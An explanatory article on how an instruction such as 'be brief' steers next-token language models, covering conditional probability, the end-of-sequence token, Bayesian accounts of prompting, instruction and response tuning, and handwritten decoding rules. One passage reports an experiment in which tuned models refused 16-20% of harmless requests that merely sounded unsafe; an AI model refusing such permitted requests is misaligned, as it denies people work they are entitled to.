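# How an instruction such as "be brief" steers a next-token language model

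## What does a next-token predictor do with the words "be brief"?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and users steer them with instructions in ordinary language, such as "be brief".

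A next-token predictor can respond to a request about the length of a whole answer because the words "be brief" become part of the text from which it computes every later prediction. They change the probabilities for the first token of the answer and for every token after it. Whether those probabilities favour a shorter answer or another continuation, such as an essay about brevity, depends on what the model learned in training.

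### From next tokens to whole answers

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a university textbook, describes how a language model processes a question. Software joins the user's message to the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer and comes before anything the user types. The book's sample system prompt includes the words "Answer concisely and correctly", so a length instruction can reach the model even when the user never gave one. The software splits this text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the layers of a neural network. The network outputs a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the result.

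There is more than one way to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the usual method for large models. A chatbot's "Retry" button draws another sample from the same distribution, according to course notes from Calvin University. The same request for a brief answer can therefore produce three sentences on one attempt and five on the next.

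Write x for the text the model has before it starts to answer, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer y is then a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

or, in compact form, p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Each factor is one next-token prediction. The instruction is in x, and x appears in every factor, so the fortieth token of the answer depends on "be brief" being there just as the first one does. It also depends on the thirty-nine tokens in between, which the instruction has already influenced.

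This formula holds for any distribution over sequences of tokens, not just those defined by language models. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) derive the product in *Large Language Models* by repeatedly applying an elementary rule of probability. Conversely, Andreas explained in a 2024 lecture at MIT that a system that can predict the next word defines a distribution over whole strings, and one can sample text from it.

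Any style of answering questions, rambling or terse, amounts to a probability distribution over texts, and the formula turns that distribution exactly into a series of next-token predictions. The common remark that a model "only predicts the next token" therefore describes only the form of the output. Whether the answer will be short depends on which text the model is predicting. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT. When the prompt asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a sensible prediction of the next line in a list of writing exercises, but it is useless as a reply to a person.

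### Which text comes next

How a model responds to "be brief" depends largely on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. Instruction tuning trains it further on example instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards responses that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly. The trained model still outputs next-token probabilities, but they now mostly reflect what a helpful assistant would write.

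The layout of the text also affects how the model continues it. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens. Special control tokens mark who is speaking and where each message ends. Before the model generates a reply, the software usually adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it. For example, "Why is the sky blue? Be brief." could plausibly be followed by another request from the same user, perhaps for an answer a child could understand. Adding the assistant marker makes an explanation of why the sky is blue the plausible continuation.

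A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed throughout a conversation. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes to make a prediction. Typing "be brief" can therefore shorten the answer without changing the weights, and the effect ends with the conversation.

### The end-of-sequence token

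An answer ends when the program picks a special end-of-sequence token from the vocabulary, which stops the loop of predicting and appending tokens. The step at which this happens determines the answer's length, unless the service imposes its own limit. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes the end token as one more candidate, selected in the same way as ordinary words. It becomes more probable as an explanation nears completion and concluding phrases appear, because the training data contains many complete answers that end that way. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a study of how providers could inflate the answers they charge for, calls the chance of picking the end token at a given step the "stop-token probability".

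An instruction can shorten an answer by raising the probability of the end token, so that the model stops sooner. It can also change the ordinary words, making the content more compact from the start. An answer about why the sky is blue might open with a remark on how long the question has fascinated people, in which case the explanation is still to come and the end token is improbable for several sentences. If it opens instead with "Air scatters blue light more than red," it could reasonably end there. Compact content therefore makes stopping likely sooner, and the two effects are hard to separate in a real answer.

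Raising the chance that a model stops can shorten its answers considerably, even if nothing else changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of ending its answer after each sentence, whatever the sentence contains. With a constant chance p, the average number of sentences is 1/p, which here is 10. Now suppose that adding "be brief" multiplies the odds of stopping by five. The odds were 1 to 9 and become 5 to 9, so the chance of stopping rises to 5/14, or about 36%, and the average falls to 14/5, or 2.8 sentences. The share of answers longer than five sentences falls from 59% to 11%.

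The example uses odds because, under softmax, adding a constant to the end token's score multiplies its odds against all the other tokens by a fixed factor. Adding only about 1.6 multiplies the odds by five. Doing this at every sentence end shortens the average answer in the example by nearly three quarters.

In practice, a model's chance of stopping is far from constant. It should be close to zero in the middle of a clause, or just after the model has written that there are four reasons and given one. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) measured the end token's probability around the point where a reference report stops, in a model that writes medical reports. Training the model specifically on the end token produced a local peak in that probability around the stopping point. Versions without this training gave the end token little probability there, even when they had other training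 aimed at the content of the reports. Stronger training on the end token made the model run on less often, but could also make it end reports too early.

A left-to-right model never outputs a length in advance. It has some chance of stopping at each token, and the length results from those chances. Newer diffusion models instead fill in a whole block of text over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a case in which one of these models settled the approximate length of its answer before the words. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model gave nearly 100% probability to end-of-sequence padding at every position beyond 55 after the first pass, while its probabilities for the earlier positions were still spread across different words. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

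### Asking for a short answer and cutting off a long one

Developers can also shorten answers without any instruction by setting a maximum number of tokens. Hugging Face's example code sets a cap of 128. The program stops generating when it reaches the cap, even mid-sentence. The cap is not part of the context, so it doesn't change any token's probability. It only cuts off the end of the answer the model would have produced anyway.

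Under greedy decoding, raising the end token's score from outside the model still only truncates the text, though it looks closer to an instruction. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) gives the argument in a study of a model that describes images. If a constant is added to the end token's score and every other score is left alone, the most probable ordinary token at the first step doesn't change, so the program picks either that token or the end token. If it picks the ordinary token, the text still matches the original, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The output must therefore match the original up to the point where it stops. With sampling, two runs no longer match word for word, but the relative chances of the ordinary tokens at any given point in the text stay the same. The words "be brief", by contrast, can shift the score of every token from the start.

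Lee also compared the two methods. Captions written with the prompt "Please describe this image briefly" averaged 74 words, against about 90 for the detailed prompt. On one set of images, 11.5% of the objects mentioned in the brief captions were not in the picture. The figure was 13.2% for captions that Lee had stopped early, at a point where they covered the same share of the real objects. That gap could be due to chance, but a gap in the same direction was statistically significant on a second set of images, so the brief captions differed from the long ones in more than where they ended.

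The clearest evidence on text answers comes from two papers by one group, both on three small and fairly old open models. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) found that "Be concise" shortened answers by 36–50%, and that the models did this by writing a different, smaller answer. The group also built a controller that acts only on the end token, so it shortens an answer by cutting off the end, which isn't necessarily the least important part. In a close check of 17 prompts, the controller removed 56 sentences, all of which contained something new, and left all 12 redundant sentences in place.

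*Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 330 questions. Its instruction asked for a complete answer of about 200 words, so it was more specific than "be brief". Another language model scored the answers out of ten.

| Method | Fewer tokens | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
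| Higher end-token score only | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |

The experiment capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some answers even from the unmodified models. The instruction nearly eliminated these cutoffs by keeping answers well below the cap. When the researchers instead truncated the original answers to a similar length, with 47.6% fewer tokens, the score fell to 6.46. The group's full system, which combines the instruction with a guarded stopping rule, scored 8.04, even though its answers kept only 37% of the original content and the truncated answers kept 58%.

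The strength of an instruction's effect depends on the model. In the same experiment, the instruction cut token use by 17.5% on Mistral-7B and 68.4% on Qwen2.5-3B. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar spread between large and small models, with identical wording and no cut-off. Large models shortened their answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, and small models by 15%.

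An instruction about length can even make an answer longer. On mathematics, Mistral-7B's answers were already short, at 183 tokens, but they grew to 260 under the full system of *Say Less, Mean Better*. The target of 200 words caused the increase, since the stopping rule can only end an answer early.

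## Why can a model trained only to predict text respond to an instruction at all?

Human writing is full of requests, and the text after a request usually depends on it. A forum user asks for the short version of a story, and someone posts two lines. A teacher writes "in one sentence" under an exercise, and the sample answer is one sentence long. To predict such text well, a model has to learn how requests change replies.

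The model learns to use such requests without anyone labelling them. At each position, training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. A model that ignored the forum user's request would predict a reply of the usual length and assign too little probability to the two-line reply, so taking the request into account reduces the prediction error.

Radford, Wu and colleagues made a similar argument in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), which introduced OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. A system that can do many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), and ordinary language can express all three. The researchers found translation demonstrations in web pages, such as a French quotation followed by "which translates as" and the English version. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because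 doing so helps it predict the text.

### Early demonstrations

GPT-2's developers tested whether a cue for brevity could make the model summarise. Internet users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a summary of a long post. The developers added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences as the summary. On ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it, although nobody had trained it to summarise.

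The summaries were still poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and GPT-2 often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. The researchers set the length themselves by keeping three sentences of its output, so the drop in the score shows that "TL;DR:" changed what GPT-2 wrote, but not that it made GPT-2 stop sooner.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) built the dependence into the training data. They trained a model on 140 GB of text labelled with control codes, most of which named the source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or a section of the discussion site Reddit. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of text x given code c. This is the same product of next-token predictions as in the previous section, with a code in place of the instruction.

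The same opening words then led to very different texts. After "A knife", the code Horror produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while Reviews produced a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. Under Relationships, "My neighbor is" became a complaint about a jerk, and under Legal it became a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool. A code is a much cruder signal than an English sentence, but CTRL shows that ordinary next-token training can let a few tokens at the start control a whole text if those tokens reliably go with a certain kind of text in the training data.

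A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger than GPT-2, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They put worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt, followed by a new case for the model to complete. This method, called few-shot prompting, leaves the weights unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones.

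Examples can also supply details that an instruction leaves out. Brown and colleagues point out that a request for a table of 200-metre world records doesn't specify what the table should include. "Be brief" is also vague, since it could mean five words or five sentences. A sample question with a one-line reply would make the intended length much clearer.

### Why a base model may write another request

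In human text, a request is not always followed by an answer. "Give me a recipe for lentil soup" could be the first item in a list of requests, or a line in a novel whose next sentence describes the cook's face. A base model gives some probability to all of these continuations, so it may write "Give me a recipe for tomato soup" instead of a recipe.

Jurafsky and Martin give another example from early work with GPT, in which the model continued the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" in English, with "The small dog crossed the road." Newer base models can fail in the same way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows the base version of Ministral 3 3B treating an instruction as text to complete. The instruction may still have an effect in such cases, because a base model can rank the right response above a response to some other instruction without writing it.

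A better prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations. Jurafsky and Martin recommend putting the instruction after the material it applies to. If "Translate English to French:" comes before a hotel review, the model may add another English sentence to the review. If the instruction comes after the review, a translation is a more natural continuation. An unfinished sentence narrows the options further. When they added "In short, our stay was" to the end of a negative review, a model completed the sentence with "not enjoyable", even though the prompt contained no request.

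Prompts can also present the exchange as a transcript. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, tried a prompt that introduced a conversation between a user and an intelligent bot that always gives useful replies, then had the user ask for a synonym for "bright". The smallest GPT-2 model produced a series of empty turns, the largest produced question marks, and one in between offered "bright" itself. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer model with fewer parameters than the two largest GPT-2 models, gave a clumsy but relevant answer about brightness and illumination, then wrote the user's next question. This was an informal trial of a single prompt, but it shows that the layout only helps a model that has learned how such transcripts continue.

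In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a much longer transcript of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning. When this transcript was placed before the user's question, models trained only to predict text behaved like assistants. People who compared the answers seemed to like them less when the prompt contained only one sample conversation. The researchers didn't include models with no prompt in this comparison because they expected them to lose the dialogue format and fail to end their turns.

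In this setup, a reply ended when the model produced "Human:", the label that introduces the user's next message. The label served as an end-of-sequence token. The sample conversations showed where it usually appears, so a prompt full of two-line replies should make it likely after about two lines.

The prompt also led the models to often avoid harmful behaviour, even though none of its conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The prompt seems to have conveyed a general character as well as a format. The persona selection model later developed this idea into an account of AI assistants.

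Askell and colleagues also explain how prompting differs from further training on the same text. Given the numbers from 1 to 63 as context, a model assigns a high probability to 64 as the next number. If the researchers instead train the model on that list and then give it no context, it doesn't assign a high probability to 64 as the first number. Training changes p(X), the probability the model assigns to a text X in general. When the model is given a prompt C, it predicts according to p(X | C), the probability that X follows C.

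### Instructions as evidence about the text

In a Bayesian account of prompting, the prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is predicting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that terse writers wrote 20% of the replies in the training data, and that "be brief" appears 30 times as often before a terse writer's reply as before anyone else's. Without the instruction, the odds that the writer is terse are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by 30, which makes them 30 to 4, or a probability of about 88%.

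Suppose also that terse writers reply briefly 90% of the time and other writers 10% of the time. Without the instruction, the chance of a short reply is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. With the instruction, it is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%.

Earlier replies by the same writer are also evidence. In this example, a short reply is nine times as likely from a terse writer as from another writer, so each short reply multiplies the odds that the writer is terse by nine. The table assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the type of writer is known.

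| Evidence in the context | Odds that the writer is terse | Probability that the writer is terse | Chance that the next reply is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% | 26% |
| One earlier short reply | 9 to 4 | 69% | 65% |
| "Be brief" | 30 to 4 | 88% | 81% |
| Two earlier short replies | 81 to 4 | 95% | 86% |
| "Be brief" and one earlier short reply | 270 to 4 | 99% | 89% |

Two sample replies thus have slightly more effect than the instruction, which is why few-shot prompts can work without stating the task. The chance of a short reply can't rise above 90%, however much evidence there is, because even terse writers sometimes write long replies.

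The calculation also shows how strongly training favours a model that uses the instruction. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If 81% of replies after "be brief" are short, a model that predicts 81% has an average penalty of 0.71 bits for guessing whether the reply is short, while a model that ignores the instruction and predicts 26% averages 1.65 bits.

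All of this assumes that a reply comes next. If a base model has only a one-in-three chance of following the request with any reply, the chance of a short reply falls from 81% to 27%. A transcript layout fixes this part of the problem by making a reply the obvious continuation.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out a mathematical version of this account for prompts made of examples. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography. The model's prediction is then an average over possible concepts:

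p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The examples suggest a concept in which a nationality follows a name. The prompt is odd, since biographies don't normally jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that the best prediction still emerges as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information to outweigh these jumps. The weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially, much as the odds in the table grow by a factor of nine with each short reply.

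They then tested the idea on artificial text generated from five known concepts. Small models learned to use examples in the prompt, and became more accurate with more and longer examples. The models didn't learn this when all the training text came from a single concept, or when it contained every possible transition between tokens but in random patterns. They therefore needed documents that each followed one of several consistent patterns, so that working out the pattern helped them predict the rest of the document.

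### Does a prompt select a known pattern or teach a new one?

The same experiments exposed gaps in the theory. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, whereas order makes no difference in the simple arithmetic above. Larger models also used examples better even when they were no better at predicting the training text. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.7% between a 12-layer and a 16-layer model with almost identical prediction error. The theory is based only on the distribution of the training text and assumes the model fits it perfectly, so it can't explain that difference.

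The theory also concerns repeated examples from a simple statistical process, so treating an English instruction such as "be brief" as evidence in the same way is an extension of it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) moves closer to practical cases by formulating a Bayesian account for large language models, whereas much of the earlier work used toy problems.

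Other explanations describe mechanisms inside the model. Jurafsky and Martin describe induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. When researchers disabled these components, models became much worse at learning from examples in the prompt. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) favours the Bayesian interpretation but also cites work showing that the transformer, the standard design for language models, can perform a form of gradient-based learning on the examples in its context. Neither mechanism rules out the Bayesian account, which describes what the predictions should be but not how the network computes them.

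Researchers disagree more substantially over whether a prompt only picks out something the model already learned in training or can teach it something new. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left both possibilities open. According to Jurafsky and Martin, examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, which suggests that examples mainly tell the model which task and format to use. The artificial-text experiments also suggest that prompts draw on what the model already learned, since the models failed when the examples followed a concept absent from their training.

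Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report a result that is harder to explain as selection alone. They trained a series of models on English text from before 1931, then gave them a few functions written in Python. That programming language appeared about 60 years later, so the models could hardly have picked it out as a familiar kind of text. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a small share of new programming problems. One model changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. All the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples, so the models may have combined copying with a general idea of reversing an operation.

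To follow "be brief", a model only needs to select a pattern it has already seen many times, because short replies and requests for them are common in ordinary writing.

### Instruction data in recent training text

Recent base models may have been trained on AI-generated text as well as ordinary human requests. *Position* (2025), a paper about how to evaluate base models, lists synthetic datasets among the usual sources of pretraining text, alongside web pages, books and code. The web also now contains many chatbot conversations that users have posted. A base model could therefore have learned how an assistant responds to "be brief" from thousands of examples.

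Some developers deliberately add instructions and answers to the training text. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method that converts ordinary documents into instruction-answer pairs, with an average of about three per document. The researchers used it to convert two existing collections into about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens of instruction data, then trained models from scratch on the converted data. These models still learn by predicting the next token, but nearly all the text they predict consists of instructions and responses to them.

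This makes it hard to interpret the success of a recent base model. Thomas guesses that Qwen handled the transcript better than GPT-2 because of the size and quality of its 36 trillion tokens of training data, and suggests that the data may have included many transcripts. The "TL;DR:" result is cleaner evidence that a model can learn to respond in some way to a cue from human text alone, because GPT-2's training data came from web links created before the end of 2017, about five years before ChatGPT appeared.

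The talkie project offers a more recent check, since its main model was meant to learn only from text written by 1930, before AI assistants existed. To train the model for conversation, Levine and colleagues took instruction–response pairs from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar books. They found enough pairs to train on, which confirms that requests and fitting replies were common in print long before chatbots. But the resulting model followed instructions poorly at first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its responses 2.0 out of 5 on average before a further round of training and 3.4 afterwards. Claude's preferences also guided that round, so the improvement came partly from a modern assistant. Some later text had also slipped into the original training data, and the model knew a few details about the Second World War.

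The project also has a modern twin of the base model for controlled comparisons. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, the twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation. Levine and colleagues found that the two performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy, but the modern one did better on knowledge. Asking both models the same questions with and without "be brief" would show how much the modern web adds to a base model's response to that instruction.

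## How little further training makes a text predictor follow instructions?

Instruction tuning still trains a model to predict the next token, but on text that the developers have chosen. For an instruction x and a good response y, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

−log p(y | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

The left side uses the probability of the whole response, and each term on the right is the penalty for one next-token prediction. Developers average this total penalty over all the pairs in the training set. According to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), they usually count only the response tokens, so the model reads the instruction but isn't trained to write one. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) also counted the instruction tokens, which helped most when long instructions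 came with short responses or when there were few training examples.

The end-of-sequence token normally counts as part of the response. Suppose a training response is the single sentence "Air scatters blue light more than red," and the base model gives the end-of-sequence token a 5% chance after it. With natural logarithms, that step adds 3.0 to the loss, whereas a word predicted with 50% probability adds 0.7. Training will therefore make stopping there much more likely. In this way, the model learns a typical length from the training responses, even if none of the instructions mentions length.

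### From a million examples to a thousand

The first instruction-tuning projects used very large datasets. FLAN, a 2021 Google project, took up to 30,000 examples from each of 62 existing datasets, about a million in total, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The tuned model got better at kinds of tasks not in the training data, but small models didn't gain in the same way. FLAN's developers suggested that small models used all their capacity on the training tasks, leaving none for generalising. T0, another 2021 model, also learned from existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers began to collect the sort of requests users actually make, as Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*.

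In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) then showed that a thousand examples could be enough. They took 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited the other 250 in the style of a helpful assistant. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples, without human feedback. Crowd workers judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. The LIMA model also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

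Zhou and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. Their other experiments fitted this idea. In a smaller model, up to 16 times as much training data from one source left quality unchanged, while more varied prompts and better answers improved it. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%.

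LIMA's training answers averaged about 685 tokens, and those selected from Stack Exchange were at least 1,200 characters long. Yet when a user ended a conversation by asking for a one-sentence summary of an essay, the version of the model trained without any conversations wrote one sentence. This is only one printed example, and the training data did include some summarisation, but it shows that the model could depart from the length of its typical training answer. Complex formats were harder. Zhou and colleagues report that as few as six training examples could determine whether the model was able to produce a text with a complicated structure.

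### How many token choices change

If tuning mostly affects style, the base model and the tuned model should agree on most tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions by greedy decoding. At every position in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had picked.

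The base model's first choice matched the further-trained model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and in the wording of refusals. The models usually agreed on the tokens that conveyed facts. They differed more near the start of an answer than later.

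At each position, the base model was continuing the chat model's text, which already read as a helpful answer, so these figures don't mean that the base model would have written 77.7% of the answer by itself. If the disagreements were evenly spread, the base model would pick a different token after four or five tokens on average, and the two texts would diverge from there.

The share of tokens on which the base and tuned models agree is also a poor measure of how their answers differ in length. In an answer of 200 tokens, including the end token, only the end token stops the answer. The base model could agree with the tuned model on the other 199 tokens, or 99.5%, and still continue past that point.

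### Training on answers without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues went further and replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 training examples with an empty string. The model therefore learned p(y), the general distribution of good responses, instead of p(y | x), the distribution of responses to a given instruction. They called this response tuning. In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt writes that response tuning began as a check in another project and that he expected it to produce a nonsense model.

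A model trained only on responses answered instructions almost as well as one trained on instruction-response pairs. The comparison used AlpacaEval, in which another language model picks the better of two answers and a correction offsets its preference for long ones. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo was included because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining text, which makes it less likely that the model had already been trained to follow instructions.

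They also looked for clues that might have revealed the missing instructions. About a tenth of LIMA's responses began by restating the question. Rewriting these responses left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%. Replacing the labels "user" and "assistant" in the layout, another possible clue, with "A" and "B" lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

To explain the result, Hewitt and colleagues proposed that base models already connect instructions to suitable responses but consider other kinds of text more likely. They tested this by taking two instructions with their responses and checking whether the model satisfied

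p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

Base Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. OLMo scored 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after it.

A made-up example shows how response tuning could use such a ranking. Suppose a base model is given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and predicts that another request will follow. Training then makes every assistant-style response 200 times as likely relative to other text, whatever the instruction.

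| Continuation | Base model | After response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Another request | 98% | 20% |
| A tiramisu recipe | 1.6% | 64% |
| A sonnet about autumn | 0.4% | 16% |

The recipe was four times as likely as the sonnet both before and after training. The base model already gave a higher probability to the answer that fitted the request, so training only had to make answers in general more likely.

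The same reasoning applies to length, but if the training responses are mostly long, tuning might also make long answers more likely whether or not the prompt says "be brief". Suppose the base model's odds of a short answer against a long one are 1 to 4 normally and 4 to 1 after "be brief". If tuning favours long answers by a factor of four, the odds become 1 to 16 without the instruction and 1 to 1 with it. "Be brief" still multiplies the odds of a short answer by 16, but half the answers are now long even with the instruction.

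The ranking test doesn't show that base models respond to requests for brevity. A model can usually distinguish a tiramisu recipe from an answer about tree planting by topic alone, but a short and a long tiramisu recipe have the same topic. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which favors short ones because each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below one. That may explain some of the pairs the models got wrong.

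### A second study of response tuning

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tried the same method on four newer models and three datasets. People and a language model judged the answers. People found 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable after response tuning on LIMA's responses, compared with 93% after ordinary instruction tuning and 5% with no tuning.

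When people compared answers from the instruction-tuned and response-tuned models, they called 82% of cases a tie. They preferred the instruction-tuned model in 13% and the response-tuned model in 5%. The GPT-4 judge, which had to choose a winner, chose the response-tuned model 40% of the time. A win rate of about 40% can therefore mean that the answers are usually about equally good.

An and colleagues also found that where the response-tuned models lost, the instruction-tuned models had often chosen a format that suited the request better. This matters for "be brief" because a model that answers every question helpfully at its usual length would do well on general quality and still ignore the instruction.

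The study's experiment on refusals is a closer test of whether a model can learn when to use a certain kind of response. The researchers mixed 500 refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 ordinary responses from LIMA, again with no instructions. The response-tuned Gemma-2-9B then refused 72% of unsafe requests, up from 24% without the added refusals. It also refused 20% of harmless requests that merely sounded unsafe. When the training data included the instructions, the model refused 80% of the unsafe requests and 16% of the harmless ones. Even without them, the model learned fairly well when to refuse, although its training data never showed the requests being refused.

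The smaller Gemma-2-2B did much worse. Response tuning raised its refusal rate only from 24% to 35%, while training on request-response pairs raised it from 30% to 69%. The refusals used for training stated which safety rule applied, which hinted at the missing requests. A short answer usually contains no hint that someone asked for brevity, so a model tuned only on responses would have to have learned the connection between that request and short answers during pretraining.

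The training responses affected how long the models' answers usually were. Llama-3.1-8B gave suitable answers in a concise style after An and colleagues trained it on 1,000 passages from news articles, which GPT-4o had edited for readability and tone. A developer can therefore make a model briefer by default by choosing shorter texts. But a model follows "be brief" only if it also writes more when nobody asks for a short answer.

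### Training on a single task

Response tuning at least shows the model what varied, helpful answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on instructions and responses of only one kind. The table gives these models' win rates against a model tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
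| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems sometimes answered in ordinary prose, as it did when asked how US states got their names. The maths model used the full style of its training data only for questions that resembled maths problems. It mostly answered other questions normally, but often ended with four hash signs and a whole number, as every solution in its training data did.

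The chess-trained models were the exception, answering almost every instruction with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. A model can learn to start with the same move whatever the instruction, and once it has written "1. e4", a chess game is the obvious continuation.

### Three handwritten rules

Since such different kinds of training had a similar effect, Hewitt and colleagues wondered whether the necessary change was simple. They tested this by writing the change themselves, in a short program that leaves the base model's weights alone and adjusts its probabilities at each step:

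p(w | text) = p_base(w | text) × p_rules(w | text) / Z

Here w is a possible next token, p_base is the base model's probability for it, and p_rules is a second distribution computed from the rules. Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. A token needs a reasonable probability under both distributions to get a high probability in the new one. The rules assign a score to each token, and softmax turns these scores into p_rules, so the formula is equivalent to adding the rules' scores to the base model's scores.

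1. The end token gains 15 × n/250 points, where n is the number of tokens in the answer so far. After 50 tokens it has gained 3 points, which multiplies its odds by about 20. After 100 tokens the factor is about 400.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. "I" loses 5 points and "should" loses 6, because the base model often used such words to avoid answering. The left angle bracket loses 4, since the model tended to repeat the labels in the prompt. An exclamation mark gains 1, as do some formatting symbols.
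3. Every token that has already appeared in the answer loses 1.5 points, which discourages the model from repeating itself. The published code also applies this penalty to the words of the instruction.

With these rules, base Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, slightly more than the model trained on maths. The win rate fell to 16.3% without the fixed scores, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 10.4% without the rule for the end token.

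That last drop shows how much of the improvement comes from stopping in time. The researchers used greedy decoding, so the first rule could only end the text earlier, as Lee's argument in the first section shows. The gain from 10.4% to 24.4% therefore came entirely from leaving out the text that would have followed.

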